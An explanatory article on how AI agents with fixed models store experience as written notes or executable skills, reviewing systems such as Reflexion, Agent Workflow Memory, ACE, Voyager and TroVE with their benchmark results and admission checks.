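# Executable skills and written notes in an AI agent's stored memory

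## What an agent with a fixed model can store

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model reads a task and chooses an action, such as clicking a link or opening a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. This repeats until the model finishes the task or runs out of steps.

How a language model responds to a given text depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In many agents, the weights do not change once the agent starts work. Researchers call such a model fixed, or frozen. On its own, it learns nothing from its work. *Metis* (2026), a paper on agent memory from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Huawei and Wuhan University, explains that once the record of a task is gone, an agent that faces a similar one has to find the solution again and tends to repeat its old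 mistakes.

Agents with fixed models can still improve with practice because they can save things between tasks. Some save notes for the model to read later, and others save programs for it to call. The same know-how can often be stored either way.

### How something saved in one task reaches the next

Suppose a small firm has an agent that downloads the electricity supplier's invoice from a website every month. At each step, the model receives a text, called the context, that contains its instructions, the task, and what has happened so far. The context and the model's weights are its only sources of information. The context has a maximum length, and each new task normally begins with a new context.

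The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. It assembles the context, runs the actions the model chooses and manages the agent's files. Because files can outlast a task, the agent can learn even though its model is fixed. Its memory store is everything it saves outside the model and can use in a later task.

A saved file is useful only if something brings it back at the right moment. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of the field, divides the process of saving and reusing information into formation, evolution and retrieval. Suppose that in October the agent wastes a dozen steps looking for the supplier's invoices under "Payments" when they are under "Documents". Formation selects whatever might be useful again from October's record. Evolution fits the new item into the store, where it may replace an outdated entry or merge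 with one on the same subject. In retrieval, the harness uses November's task to search the store and passes what it finds to the model.

Agents commonly search the store by turning the task and every stored item into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then taking the items whose numbers are closest to the task's. Some systems then use a language model to remove poor matches. Some search only once, at the start of a task, while others search again as needed.

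*Metis* puts the whole cycle in one line:

M_k = Reflect(M_{k−1}, τ_k)

Here τ_k is the record of actions and results from task k, and M_k is the store after that task. The store begins empty. "Reflect" stands for any process that reads the record and updates the store, usually a language model instructed to look for lessons. The update changes only M, not the model that acts.

If the model is fixed, an agent's makers cannot train experience into its weights. They can save the model's internal numerical states, but people cannot easily read them. Notes and programs belong to what Hu and colleagues call token-level memory, which consists of separate items outside the model that a person can open, correct or delete.

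### One invoice, four ways to save it

After October the agent could save a fact, a set of written steps, a piece of code to read as an example, or a function to call. The code might look like this:

```
def download_invoice(month):
    """Save the supplier's invoice for a month, e.g. '2026-11'."""
    click("Billing")
    click("Documents")
    select("month", month)
    click("Download PDF")
```

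| What the agent saves | What the model sees in November | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | "The supplier keeps invoices under Documents, not Payments." | The model works out the clicks for itself. |
| Written steps | "Open Billing, then Documents. Choose the month. Press Download PDF." | The model follows the steps, choosing one action at a time. |
| Code as an example | The full text of the program above | The model reads it, then acts in the same way or writes something similar. |
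| A function | The name `download_invoice(month)` and its one-line description | The model writes one call, and the harness runs all four steps. |

The fact leaves the model the most to work out, but it is also the most likely to help with other tasks, such as finding an old contract on the same site. The written steps leave less to work out, but the model may not follow all of them. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) describes agents that retrieve a written workflow and then leave out some of its intermediate steps. The function removes that risk because the harness runs every line in order.

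The last two rows of the table, the example and the function, are hard to tell apart because they can be identical files on disk.

### Sorting by use

*Metis* classifies stored items "by how the agent consumes the stored experience", regardless of their format. An item counts as text memory if the harness puts it into the context for the model to read and reason about. It counts as code memory if the agent can invoke it directly, without working out the procedure again. Code pasted into the context is therefore text memory. For example, the skills stored by the agent SkillX contain working code, but they count as text memory because the model has to read that code before acting.

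Notes and executable skills differ in the same way. A note is stored text that affects behavior only when the model reads it, and it can state a fact or describe a procedure. An executable skill is a stored program that the agent can run by name without rereading its steps. So the invoice agent's fact, written steps and pasted code are all notes, and only the function is a skill.

The distinction between notes and functions matters because the model sees more of a note than of a function. In the *Metis* experiments, the full text of a note went into the context, so the model could adapt it, use half of it or ignore it. For a function, the model saw only the signature (the name and the inputs it takes) and a short description. It called the function without seeing the code and relied on whatever steps the code contained. Suppose the supplier renames the "Documents" link to "Files". A model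 with the written steps in its context can notice that the link they mention isn't on the page, but a model that calls `download_invoice` may never have seen the word "Documents".

Strictly speaking, the criterion classifies each use of a file, not the file itself, because the same file can serve as a note at one time and a skill at another. Many agents can write a short program as their next action, so a model that has read the pasted code can copy it out and have the harness run it. The website then receives the same clicks as it would from a function call, but the steps have still passed through the model, which could have changed them and used time and computation to write them out. A harness can also let a model open a function's file and read it, for example to find out why the function failed.

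### Two places to put a new item

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, give the distinction a compact notation. Their agent works on websites. It has a language model, a memory M, and a set A that holds everything the agent can do in one step. At first A contains only primitive actions, the ones the harness offers from the start, such as clicking, typing into a box, or sending the user a message. The agent's behavior is a policy, a rule that gives the next action from what has happened so far:

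π(action | history; M, A)

Now let d be something the agent has learned from a finished task. If d is a note, the agent adds it to memory:

M becomes M ∪ {d}

The sign ∪ means "together with", so the new memory is the old one plus d. If d is an executable skill, it goes into the action set instead:

A becomes A ∪ {d}

Neither case changes the model's weights. If the invoice agent saves the written steps, it adds one item to M, and its available actions in November are the same clicks as in October. If it saves the function instead, it adds one item to A, and in November it can do in one step what used to take four. Skills can also call earlier skills, so a later function that downloads twelve invoices for the tax return could call `download_invoice` twelve times.

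M and A are less separate than they look in the notation, because Wang and colleagues give both to the model as context. The model can hardly call a function whose name it has never seen. Adding a skill therefore changes both what the model reads and what the agent can do. In one experiment, they put finished programs into M but not into A. The model often tried to call the programs anyway, and the calls failed because the harness can run a program by name only if it is in A.

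Adding `download_invoice` to A makes the agent more likely to reach the right page, because the model has fewer decisions to make along the way. It doesn't let the agent reach any new pages, since the skill consists entirely of clicks and a menu choice that the agent could already make.

### "Declarative" and "procedural"

Papers on agent memory often use two older words for this territory, and the words do not line up with M and A.

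In psychology, the distinction between declarative and procedural memory goes back to a patient known as H.M. In 1953 surgeons removed the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of his brain to relieve his epilepsy. Afterwards he could form no lasting memories of facts or events, but he could still learn new movements. Schwartz and Drayson, in *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science*, recount how he learned over ten trials to trace a star while seeing the star, his hand and the pencil only in a mirror. After a 1980 paper by Neal Cohen and Larry Squire, psychologists called the kind of memory he had lost declarative and the kind he had kept procedural.

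In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, the philosopher Jason Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer question whether the case shows a clean break between knowing facts and having skills. They point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he did the task, used them, and then forgot having used them.

In the 1970s, computer scientists disagreed about the form in which a program should hold what it knows. Winograd (1974), who had built SHRDLU, a program that held conversations about moving toy blocks, treated formal logic and ordinary programs as "two opposite poles" in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*. In a logical system, knowledge consists of separate statements, such as "every dog has an owner", and a general method of proof combines them. Anyone can add a statement without changing the rest. But the system has to search for the relevant statements,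 and Winograd estimated that doubling their number squared the running time. Most systems at the time handled fewer than a hundred. An ordinary program doesn't need to search, because the programmer has decided in advance what runs when. But changing one part can disrupt others that rely on it, and the program does only what somebody planned for.

Winograd returned to this trade-off in a 1975 essay, "Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy". A blog post, *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012), quotes the essay's remark that "many things we know are best seen as procedures". Winograd's example was a robot whose knowledge of how to stack blocks is a program that stacks them.

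The post also repeats an example from the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner, who trace the distinction to AI. A database can contain the sentence "every human is mortal", which is consulted whenever a new person comes up, or it can have a routine that marks each new person as mortal on entry. Both databases give the same answer about Socrates, but only the first has the general statement written down.

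Psychologists used "procedural" to describe memory of how to do something. In the AI dispute of the 1970s, it described any knowledge in the form of a program, even a plain fact such as mortality. The invoice agent's written steps are procedural in the psychologists' sense because they tell the agent how to do something. In the AI sense they are declarative, because they are sentences that a model has to consult and interpret.

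Recent work on agents mostly classifies memory as declarative or procedural by its content. Hu and colleagues call an agent's factual memory declarative and its memory of experience procedural. They count records of past cases, strategies in words, and executable functions as experience. *TalentRL* (2026) divides procedural memory into natural-language and executable kinds, and gives Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, as an example of the executable kind. *SoK* (2026), a paper on agent skills, borrows its terms from ACT-R, a theory of human thinking in which procedural memory consists of rules that pair a condition with an action. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) applies the term "procedural" to skills that bundle instructions with code.

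This loose usage can cause problems even within a single paper. *Always-On Agents* (2026) classes plans, scripts and reflections (an agent's written comments on its own failures) as procedural skills. It then argues that such skills need stricter control than facts, because a recalled fact is evidence the model may weigh, while a recalled skill is a callable action. This is a good argument about functions, but it doesn't apply to reflections, which can't be called. When a paper describes an agent's memory as procedural, readers still have to check whether the memory contains anything executable.

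### Two questions

Self-modification, in a broad sense, is a change an AI system makes to what determines its own later behavior. In the notation above, the policy, M and A all help determine that behavior. With a fixed model, the policy's weights stay constant, but the agent that saved "look under Documents" in October behaves differently in November, and so does the agent that saved `download_invoice`. Is adding the function to A closer to self-modification than adding the sentence to M, or are they the same kind of change in different formats?

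The other question, for people who write rules on self-improving AI in companies or government, is whether a stored program should face requirements that a stored note does not. Their rules have to specify which changes need a test, a log entry or a person's approval.

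## How agents write and reread notes

Most systems that let an agent learn without changing its model store mainly text, according to *Metis*. A sentence takes little effort to write and needs no testing before it is stored, but the system needs a way to decide which sentences are worth keeping.

### From a finished task to a stored lesson

A language model called the reflector usually writes the notes after reading the record of a finished task. It can be the model that did the task or a different one. In the *Metis* experiments, GPT-4o did the tasks and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the notes.

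Records can be long, so the Metis harness first gives the reflector a shortened copy. The reflector can then retrieve any step in full. After a failure, it looks for the cause and can check its guess by trying actions in the same environment. After a success, it looks for wasted steps.

Each note the reflector writes is a fact about the environment, a plan for a recurring job, or a pitfall. A pitfall has a trigger, a mistake and a consequence. For example, when looking for an invoice, the agent opened "Payments" and wasted a dozen steps. The reflector's input also includes the wording of recent tasks, which helps it write plans that fit more than one of them. If the last three requests were for three different months, the plan should let the month vary.

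The reflector can merge a note on finding the September invoice and another on finding October's into one note on finding any invoice. If a new record contradicts an old note, the reflector writes a corrected one. Metis keeps the old note but marks it as invalid so that later searches skip it. Simpler designs only add notes, so searches can still return outdated ones after the website changes.

All of this works only if the reflector can detect whether the task succeeded. That is often hard because some failures produce no error message, such as when an agent downloads the wrong month's invoice.

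### Comments on failed attempts

The agent in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) writes a note whenever an attempt fails and then tries the same task again. It keeps only the last one to three notes.

In one test on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then it went to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried twice to switch one on. After the failure, the model stored a comment saying that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. The comment included the plan "I will go to desk 1, find the lamp, then look for the mug".

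That diagnosis is doubtful, since the real mistake was walking away from the lamp. On the second attempt the agent went to desk 1, still took the mug first, switched on the lamp and finished. The note was half wrong, but it included the lamp's location, and the model could ignore the rest.

Over twelve rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 of the 134 chores. An agent that started over after each failure, without comments, stopped improving after six or seven rounds and ended up 22 percentage points lower. Both agents retried the same chores, though, so the result provides little evidence about whether a lesson from one task helps with another.

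The programming experiments show how much the benefit of reflection depends on good feedback. The model wrote its own tests for each program and reflected on the ones that failed. This raised the share of problems solved from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the quality of the tests. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, the model solved 52% when it reflected without any tests and 60% with no reflection.

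Researchers still use the method. The agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) stores a written plan after a failure and drops the oldest plan once it has three.

### Procedures from successful runs

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) builds notes from successful runs instead. The agent works through a series of tasks on a website, and after each one a language model judges whether the run succeeded. If it did, a model picks out the parts likely to come up again, describes each in words, and replaces the details with placeholders. For example, from an order for dry cat food, it might keep only the steps for finding a product, with `{product-name}` in place of "dry cat food".

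One entry that their system wrote, for searching on Amazon, begins with a sentence on when to use it. Four lines follow:

| Stored line | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| `[textbox] Search Amazon -> TYPE: {search-term}` | Type the product into the search box |
| `[button] Go -> CLICK` | Start the search |
| `[span] Sort by: -> CLICK` | Open the sorting menu |
| `[option] {sort-option} -> CLICK` | Pick an order, such as lowest price first |

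This is a note, though it looks a bit like a program, because the model reads the lines and chooses each click itself. Some entries are less general. One for a forum site has the agent click on element 42, which helps only if the page gives the same link that number next time.

On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites, the agent using GPT-4 completed 35.5% of tasks. The best earlier agent without human-written workflows completed 23.5%, or 15.0% when it saw pages in the same format as this agent. On the map website, most of the improvement came within the first 40 tasks. Later workflows could build on earlier ones. For example, the agent extended a procedure for finding a place by name into one for finding a place's zip code.

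It's less clear how much the careful wording contributed. Wang, Mao and colleagues also tried a version that stored successful action sequences almost unchanged, without having a model summarize them, and it completed 35.6% of tasks. On a second benchmark, Mind2Web, the summaries did help slightly. A larger worry is that the judge may approve a run that failed. The agent then stores a wrong procedure, which can hurt its later performance.

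Later systems differ in what they keep from a run. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) describes Memp, which can revise its stored procedures as new evidence comes in, and ReasoningBank, which keeps the reasoning behind key decisions and so builds up a lot of text quickly.

### A playbook that grows by small edits

As an agent's notes grow, they need tidying, but having a model rewrite them all after every task can make the agent less accurate. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps such as email, payments and music. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system that rewrites its notes in full. After 60 updates, the notes were 18,282 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write text), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model condensed the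 notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had managed with no notes.

ACE keeps a "playbook" of separate entries, each with an identifier and two counters for how often the entry has helped or done harm. The model doing the task marks which entries were useful and which were misleading. A second model call, the reflector, extracts lessons from the record, and a third, the curator, turns them into a few new entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook, so no model ever rewrites the whole store and summarizes away existing entries. The system also removes near-duplicates from time to time.

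With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average of four AppWorld scores from 42.4% to 59.4% when the reflector could see correct solutions to the training tasks. Without those solutions, the average still reached 57.2%, since the reflector can also learn from code that crashes. On the benchmark's normal test set, ACE improved the average by 17.0 points when it made small edits to the playbook, but by only 3.6 when a model rewrote the playbook each time.

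ACE can hurt performance when feedback is poor. On FiNER, a test of labeling items in financial documents, the model scored 70.7% with no playbook and 67.3% when it built one as it worked, without learning the right answers.

ACE follows a fixed procedure for writing notes. The system in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also revises its instructions for keeping notes. Its notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, and it reached a higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer practice runs.

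### The cost of rereading

The model rereads the playbook at every step, which can mean dozens of times in a long task. Zhang and colleagues report that ACE raised the input from about 172,000 tokens per task to about 366,000.

The *Metis* comparison, also on AppWorld, found a steeper increase. On the benchmark's official split, where the test tasks combine apps in ways that are rare in training, the results were:

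| | Tokens per task | Steps per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 112,600 | 14.55 | 51.8% |
| ACE | 422,400 | 13.60 | 53.6% |

The agent took slightly fewer steps with ACE, but used about 31,000 tokens per step instead of 8,000. On a second split, where the test included variants of training tasks, ACE doubled token use from 101,700 to 204,800 and raised the share of tasks completed from 54.8% to 57.7%.

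These gains are much smaller than those Zhang and colleagues found. The Metis researchers ran ACE with a different model, as a competitor to their own system, and gave it one pass through the training tasks, while Zhang and colleagues allowed up to five. The number of passes can't fully explain the gap, because even in Zhang and colleagues' single-pass test, the agent with ACE completed 8.3 percentage points more of the normal test tasks than the agent without it.

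Token counts also overstate the bill, because providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. When Zhang and colleagues ran ACE on GPT-5.1, 92% of its input qualified for this discount, which cut the cost of input by 83%. An agent without a playbook gets discounts too, so this figure doesn't measure how much ACE adds to the bill.

The other way to save tokens is to retrieve only the notes that seem relevant, but the search can miss useful ones. SkillX, which was also in the Metis comparison, found nothing to retrieve for 20.8% of the test tasks, so the agent had to solve those from scratch.

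### Keeping the whole record

An agent could also skip writing notes and keep everything it has seen in its context. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared this with several memory systems. The benchmark has six tasks, each a series of related problems with a hidden pattern that an agent can learn only by working through them. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic column names and scores higher the fewer searches it needs. The database changes after question 20, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

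A strong model can score well without learning anything, so they also ran each system on every problem with no history. The gain from experience is then

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Their "reward" measure is similar, but it compares every system with the same baseline, GPT-5.4 with no history. These are the results for the systems that used GPT-5.4, in percent, with 95% confidence intervals:

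| What the agent keeps | Reward | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole record | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Mem0: extracted facts, ten retrieved at each step | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| A notepad that the model updates | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| ACE | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.80 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the whole record works better than using a dedicated memory system. The evidence is clear for ACE, which also cost more than three times as much, but not for Mem0, which tied with the whole record on gain and had an overlapping range on reward. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the whole record scored 22.3 on reward, compared with 3.5 for the notepad. But ACE had the highest score of any system at fixing bugs in two software projects, and Mem0 did better than the whole record on the database questions.

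The series were short, with between 12 and 120 problems each. An agent that works for months will eventually fill any context and have to leave something out. But for short stretches of work, the finding counts against note-taking systems, because a summary can omit information from the full record but can't add any. Other researchers have since built more tests. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses sequences of professional assignments, and *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) measures whether agents that do machine-learning research improve from one project to the next.

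An agent may not use relevant information even when it is in its notes. In another of Asawa and colleagues' tasks, an agent reads a series of medical studies of an invented disease and, after each study, estimates survival for 36 groups of patients. No study measures everything, so the agent has to fill the gaps from earlier studies. By the fifteenth study, its notepad contained relevant material from the earlier ones. But the agent decided that 28 of the groups "don't apply here", because the new study lacked the variables that defined them, and it submitted the same estimate for all 28. It scored barely better than it would have by giving the study's average for everyone.

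## How agents write, test and call their own programs

A partly wrong note can still help, as the Reflexion agent's comment about the lamp did, but when a stored program runs, its mistakes run too. However, an agent can test a program by running it before saving it, which it can't do with a written note. Most systems that store programs therefore require new code to pass a test, called an admission check, before adding it to the library. Some of these checks establish much less about the code than others.

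### From a task to a stored program

The best-known early skill library belongs to an agent that plays Minecraft. Players gather materials and craft them into tools, which let them collect better materials, progressing from wood to stone, iron and diamond. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to the game and told it to discover as many different things as possible. The model itself did not change, and the agent stored what it learned in a library of JavaScript functions.

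In one example, a first GPT-4 call proposes crafting a stone shovel as the next task, based on what the agent is carrying, what is nearby and which tasks it has completed or failed. A second call writes a function for the task. The prompt for this call lists the actions available from the start, such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`, and the five stored programs that look most relevant. It also includes an instruction to make the function general enough to reuse.

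The first shovel program failed because the agent had too few sticks. Messages from the game showed that it needed two more, and two more planks to make them from. GPT-4 then added lines that count the sticks, make more from planks if necessary, and cut wood if the planks run short too. Other programs stop with an error, such as one that tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft. GPT-4 changed the item to a wooden axe.

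After each round, a separate GPT-4 call, the critic, judges whether the agent has completed the task and, if not, suggests what to do differently. The agent gets four rounds before it moves on to another task.

Once the critic approves, GPT-3.5 describes the function in at most six sentences, and the harness stores the program under that description. For a later task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for how to do it. The harness combines the suggestion with the latest messages from the game and retrieves the five programs whose descriptions match best, so retrieval depends on text even though the library's skills are all code.

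### Skills that call other skills

One of Voyager's stored programs makes planks. In simplified form, it reads:

```
craftWoodenPlanks:
    log = a kind of log in the inventory, if there is one
    if there is no log:
        mineWoodLog()
    planks = the kind of planks that this log makes
    craftItem(planks)
```

`mineWoodLog` is another program the agent learned. A program for mining cobblestone similarly calls `craftWoodenPickaxe` if the agent has no pickaxe. One for smelting iron calls `craftFurnace`, so GPT-4 didn't have to work out how to build a furnace when it wrote the smelting program.

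The planks program has a bug. If the agent starts without a log, the program mines one but doesn't check the inventory again, so `log` is still empty and the last line requests planks without giving a name. It still got into the library, probably because the agent was already carrying a log when it ran the code.

The critic was unlikely to detect this, since it is given the task and the agent's condition afterwards but not the code. Under the rules of thumb in its instructions, rotten flesh in the inventory means that the agent killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar means that it ate. An agent that was already full would therefore pass an eating task without eating. The critic also sometimes missed real successes, such as when it did not count string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider.

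The critic's input also limits which tasks the agent tries to learn. The prompt for proposing tasks instructs GPT-4 to avoid any that need visual confirmation, such as placing four torches, because this version of the model could only read text.

### What Voyager's library added

In 160 rounds of writing or revising code, Voyager discovered 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. Voyager needed 6 rounds on average to make a wooden tool, while AutoGPT, which splits a goal into smaller ones, needed 92 and Reflexion never made one. But Wang, Xie and colleagues had adapted the other agents from text tasks, and none of those agents had a comparable way of getting a steady supply of suitable next tasks.

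The library accounts for little of Voyager's early lead. Without it, Voyager made a wooden tool in 7 rounds and an iron tool in 29, while the full version took 21 rounds to make an iron tool. Proposing tasks at random cut the number of items by 93%, and removing the critic cut it by 73%. The library mattered later, when the version without it tended to level off. Only the full version made a diamond tool, in one of three runs.

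A second experiment isolates the library better. Wang, Xie and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and gave it four tasks it had not done before, with three attempts at each:

| Task | Rounds without the library | Rounds with the library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 36 (succeeded twice) | 19 |
| Golden sword | 30 | 18 |
| Lava bucket | 27 | 21 |
| Compass | 26 | 18 |

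Voyager could do nearly all of this without stored programs, but it took longer. AutoGPT failed all twelve attempts on its own and succeeded in four when it could use Voyager's library. With so few attempts, the exact figures don't mean much, though the results went in the same direction on all four tasks.

### A strong model writes, a cheap model calls

AutoGPT's four successes suggest that an agent can benefit from programs it did not write. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to save money. GPT-4 wrote one Python function for each type of problem, and the weaker but much cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo used it.

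One type of problem gives clues about the order of five objects. GPT-4 received three solved examples and wrote a function that tries every possible order until one fits all the clues. It then wrote calls to the function for three more solved examples, and the harness checked the answers. GPT-3.5 used these calls as examples. For each new problem, it only had to translate the clues into the right format, and the function found the order.

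Cai and colleagues tested six types of problem, with 240 problems of each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Type of problem | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's function | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| Tracking five objects through swaps | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Closing open brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
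| Finding a number from its remainders | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Finding a time for a meeting | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |

Let c be the cost of one GPT-3.5 call and C the cost of one GPT-4 call. At the time, C was more than 15 times c. For n problems, the costs are roughly:

GPT-4 alone: nC

GPT-3.5 with a function from GPT-4: nc + C

The single C is the cost of writing the function, which doesn't grow with n. If C is 15c, solving 240 problems with GPT-4 costs 3,600c. Even if writing and checking the function takes ten GPT-4 calls instead of one, the second method costs 240c + 150c = 390c, about a ninth as much, and is cheaper from the eleventh problem on. This assumes that all model calls are equally long, which they aren't, but the gap is large enough that the second method would still cost less.

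GPT-3.5 did much worse when it got examples of GPT-4's written reasoning instead of a function. It solved 36.8% of the ordering problems and 63.2% of the tracking problems.

The method needs a strong model to write the code. GPT-3.5 failed all five attempts to write a function for three of the six problem types, mainly because its code worked only on the examples it had seen. A model can also call a good function incorrectly. On the bracket problems, GPT-4 scored 87.5% with the function, below GPT-3.5 with the same function, because GPT-4 sometimes closed brackets itself before passing the text to the function.

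### Keeping the toolbox small

One function per type of problem is enough when the problems in each type look alike. When questions vary more, an agent can end up with almost as many functions as questions. An earlier method called CREATOR produced 875 functions for 881 algebra problems. A model choosing among hundreds of near-duplicates can easily pick the wrong one or fail to find the one it needs.

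Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024), in *TroVE*, built a toolbox that can both grow and shrink. For each question, the model writes fifteen solutions. Five must use functions from the toolbox, five must create a new function, and five must do neither. The harness runs them all, discards those that crash and takes the most common answer. If several solutions gave that answer, it picks the one with the fewest operations. It then saves any new function the chosen solution used. The system never needs access to the correct answer.

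Every 200 questions, the harness also removes functions that the agent has rarely used. After n questions, the minimum number of uses is

½ × log₁₀(n)

The threshold is 1.15 after 200 questions and reaches 2 only after 10,000, so in practice the rule mostly deletes functions that helped with only one question.

Using GPT-4, TroVE solved 72% of the algebra problems with 16 functions, while CREATOR solved 65% with 875. On questions about tables, TroVE scored 92% with 38 functions and CREATOR 81% with 4,595. Creating functions without reusing them can even lower accuracy. CodeLlama, a much smaller model, answered 37% of questions about images correctly with only the basic functions it started with. It scored 16% when it wrote new functions for each question separately, and 44% with TroVE. The CodeLlama figures are from each method's best of five runs, so they are probably all a little high.

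### Practicing on websites

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent choose its own tasks on websites, as Voyager did in a game, before any user has asked it for anything. GPT-4o looks at a site, proposes a short skill that might be useful, and tries it by clicking and typing. A second model call judges the attempt from the list of actions, the screenshots and the changes on the site. If the attempt succeeded, GPT-4o turns it into a Python function, and the harness scans the code for common mistakes.

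The function then has to pass a test. The harness runs it as is if it needs no inputs; otherwise, the model makes some up for the test. One function, for the medical site Drugs.com, identifies a pill from its stamped text, color and shape. Comments in its code record a test with a white oval pill and an earlier failure, when several buttons matched the name "Search" and the program had no way to select the right one. The later version specifies the exact button.

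After 160 rounds of practice on each site, the agent completed 29.8% of WebArena's tasks, up from 22.6% without the functions. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, improved from 9.2% to 14.1% using functions that GPT-4o had written. On 57 tasks from four live websites, the success rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, but it did not improve on one of the sites, a car site. In four of the nine tasks there, the agent used the functions to reach the right page but failed at the last steps, which required it to interpret what was on the page.

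The agent began to combine earlier functions into new ones, as in Minecraft. One function closes a pop-up and then applies two search filters, calling a separate earlier function for each. But the model didn't always use the library well. Asked to save a hamburger recipe, it overlooked a function that would have found one. On another task it picked the right recipe search but entered "chocolate chip, -nuts" as the ingredient, and the search returned no results.

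Practicing on a live website is riskier than practicing in Minecraft because every test is also a real action. Zheng and colleagues told the agent not to create accounts or contact people while exploring, and when evaluating it on live sites, they checked each action themselves before it ran.

### Tools built in the middle of a task

Some newer agents write a program when they find they need one. According to *MCP-Zero* (2025), Alita, an agent from 2025, searches the web for suitable code, downloads it, sets up the software the code needs and runs it. Alita scored 87.27% on the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, but *Autogenesis* (2026) points out that this figure counts a question as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

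The agent in *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with no tools. One part of the agent decides whether the existing tools are enough for a question, another writes any that are missing, and a third answers the question. If the third part gets stuck, it can pause and request a new tool. The agent works on questions in batches, and after each batch a model merges tools that do the same thing.

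The agent built only 97 tools over the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be hard for AI. Three of the most popular tools searched the web, read a page and evaluated a mathematical expression. The agent scored 48.0%, compared with 45.8% for the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, with ready-made web search and a Python interpreter. The difference was much larger on DeepSearchQA, a test of long web searches (73.5% against 56.6%), and on a test of financial research (65.0% against 49.9%). These comparisons don't show how much the saved tools contributed, because the agent also divided up its work differently.

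For that, a better comparison is between the agent starting from nothing and the same agent starting with the tools it had built on Humanity's Last Exam:

| Test | Accuracy from nothing | Accuracy with earlier tools | New tools from nothing | New tools with earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | 73.5% | 74.6% | 34 | 23 |
| FinSearchComp (finance) | 65.0% | 65.4% | 18 | 8 |
| xbench ScienceQA | 76.5% | 80.2% | 13 | 0 |
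| xbench DeepSearch | 59.7% | 60.6% | 16 | 0 |

Reusing old tools spared the agent most of the work of writing new ones but improved its accuracy only slightly. Voyager's results in a new world were similar, with the library mostly reducing the number of rounds needed. If an agent can write a program whenever it needs one, storing the program saves effort but adds little to what the agent can do.

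### What passing a check establishes

Models can produce plausible programs cheaply, so a library is only as good as its filter. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, calls the line between candidate and admitted skills the most important boundary in the whole process. The filters fall into a few kinds:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
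| The program runs without an error | It can reach its last line | The result |
| It runs on inputs that a model made up | It can reach its last line on those inputs | The result, and any case the model didn't think of |
| A model judges the outcome | One run seemed to achieve the task | The judgment, and cases that the run didn't reach |
| Several solutions agree | The answer wasn't a fluke of one attempt | A mistake that the attempts share |
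| It gives known right answers | It is right on those examples | Examples of a different kind |
| A formal proof | It obeys the rules that someone wrote down | Anything the rules leave out |
| A person reviews it | The reviewer found no serious fault | Faults that the reviewer missed |

The label given to a system's check can be misleading. Voyager has GPT-4 judge the agent's inventory, but Li and *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) both list this check as a unit test, which is a small automatic test that compares a program's result with the right one.

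The Yunjue agent relies on the first check in the table. Li, Yang and colleagues argue that a program either succeeds or stops with an error, which gives the agent a clear signal without human help. But this check misses programs that run without an error and return the wrong result, such as the wrong month's invoice. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026), which turns scientific resources into skills, also runs programs on artificial data and requires stable outputs. The paper rightly describes its tests as a minimum standard, since a function that always fetches the wrong month's invoice would still pass the stability test.

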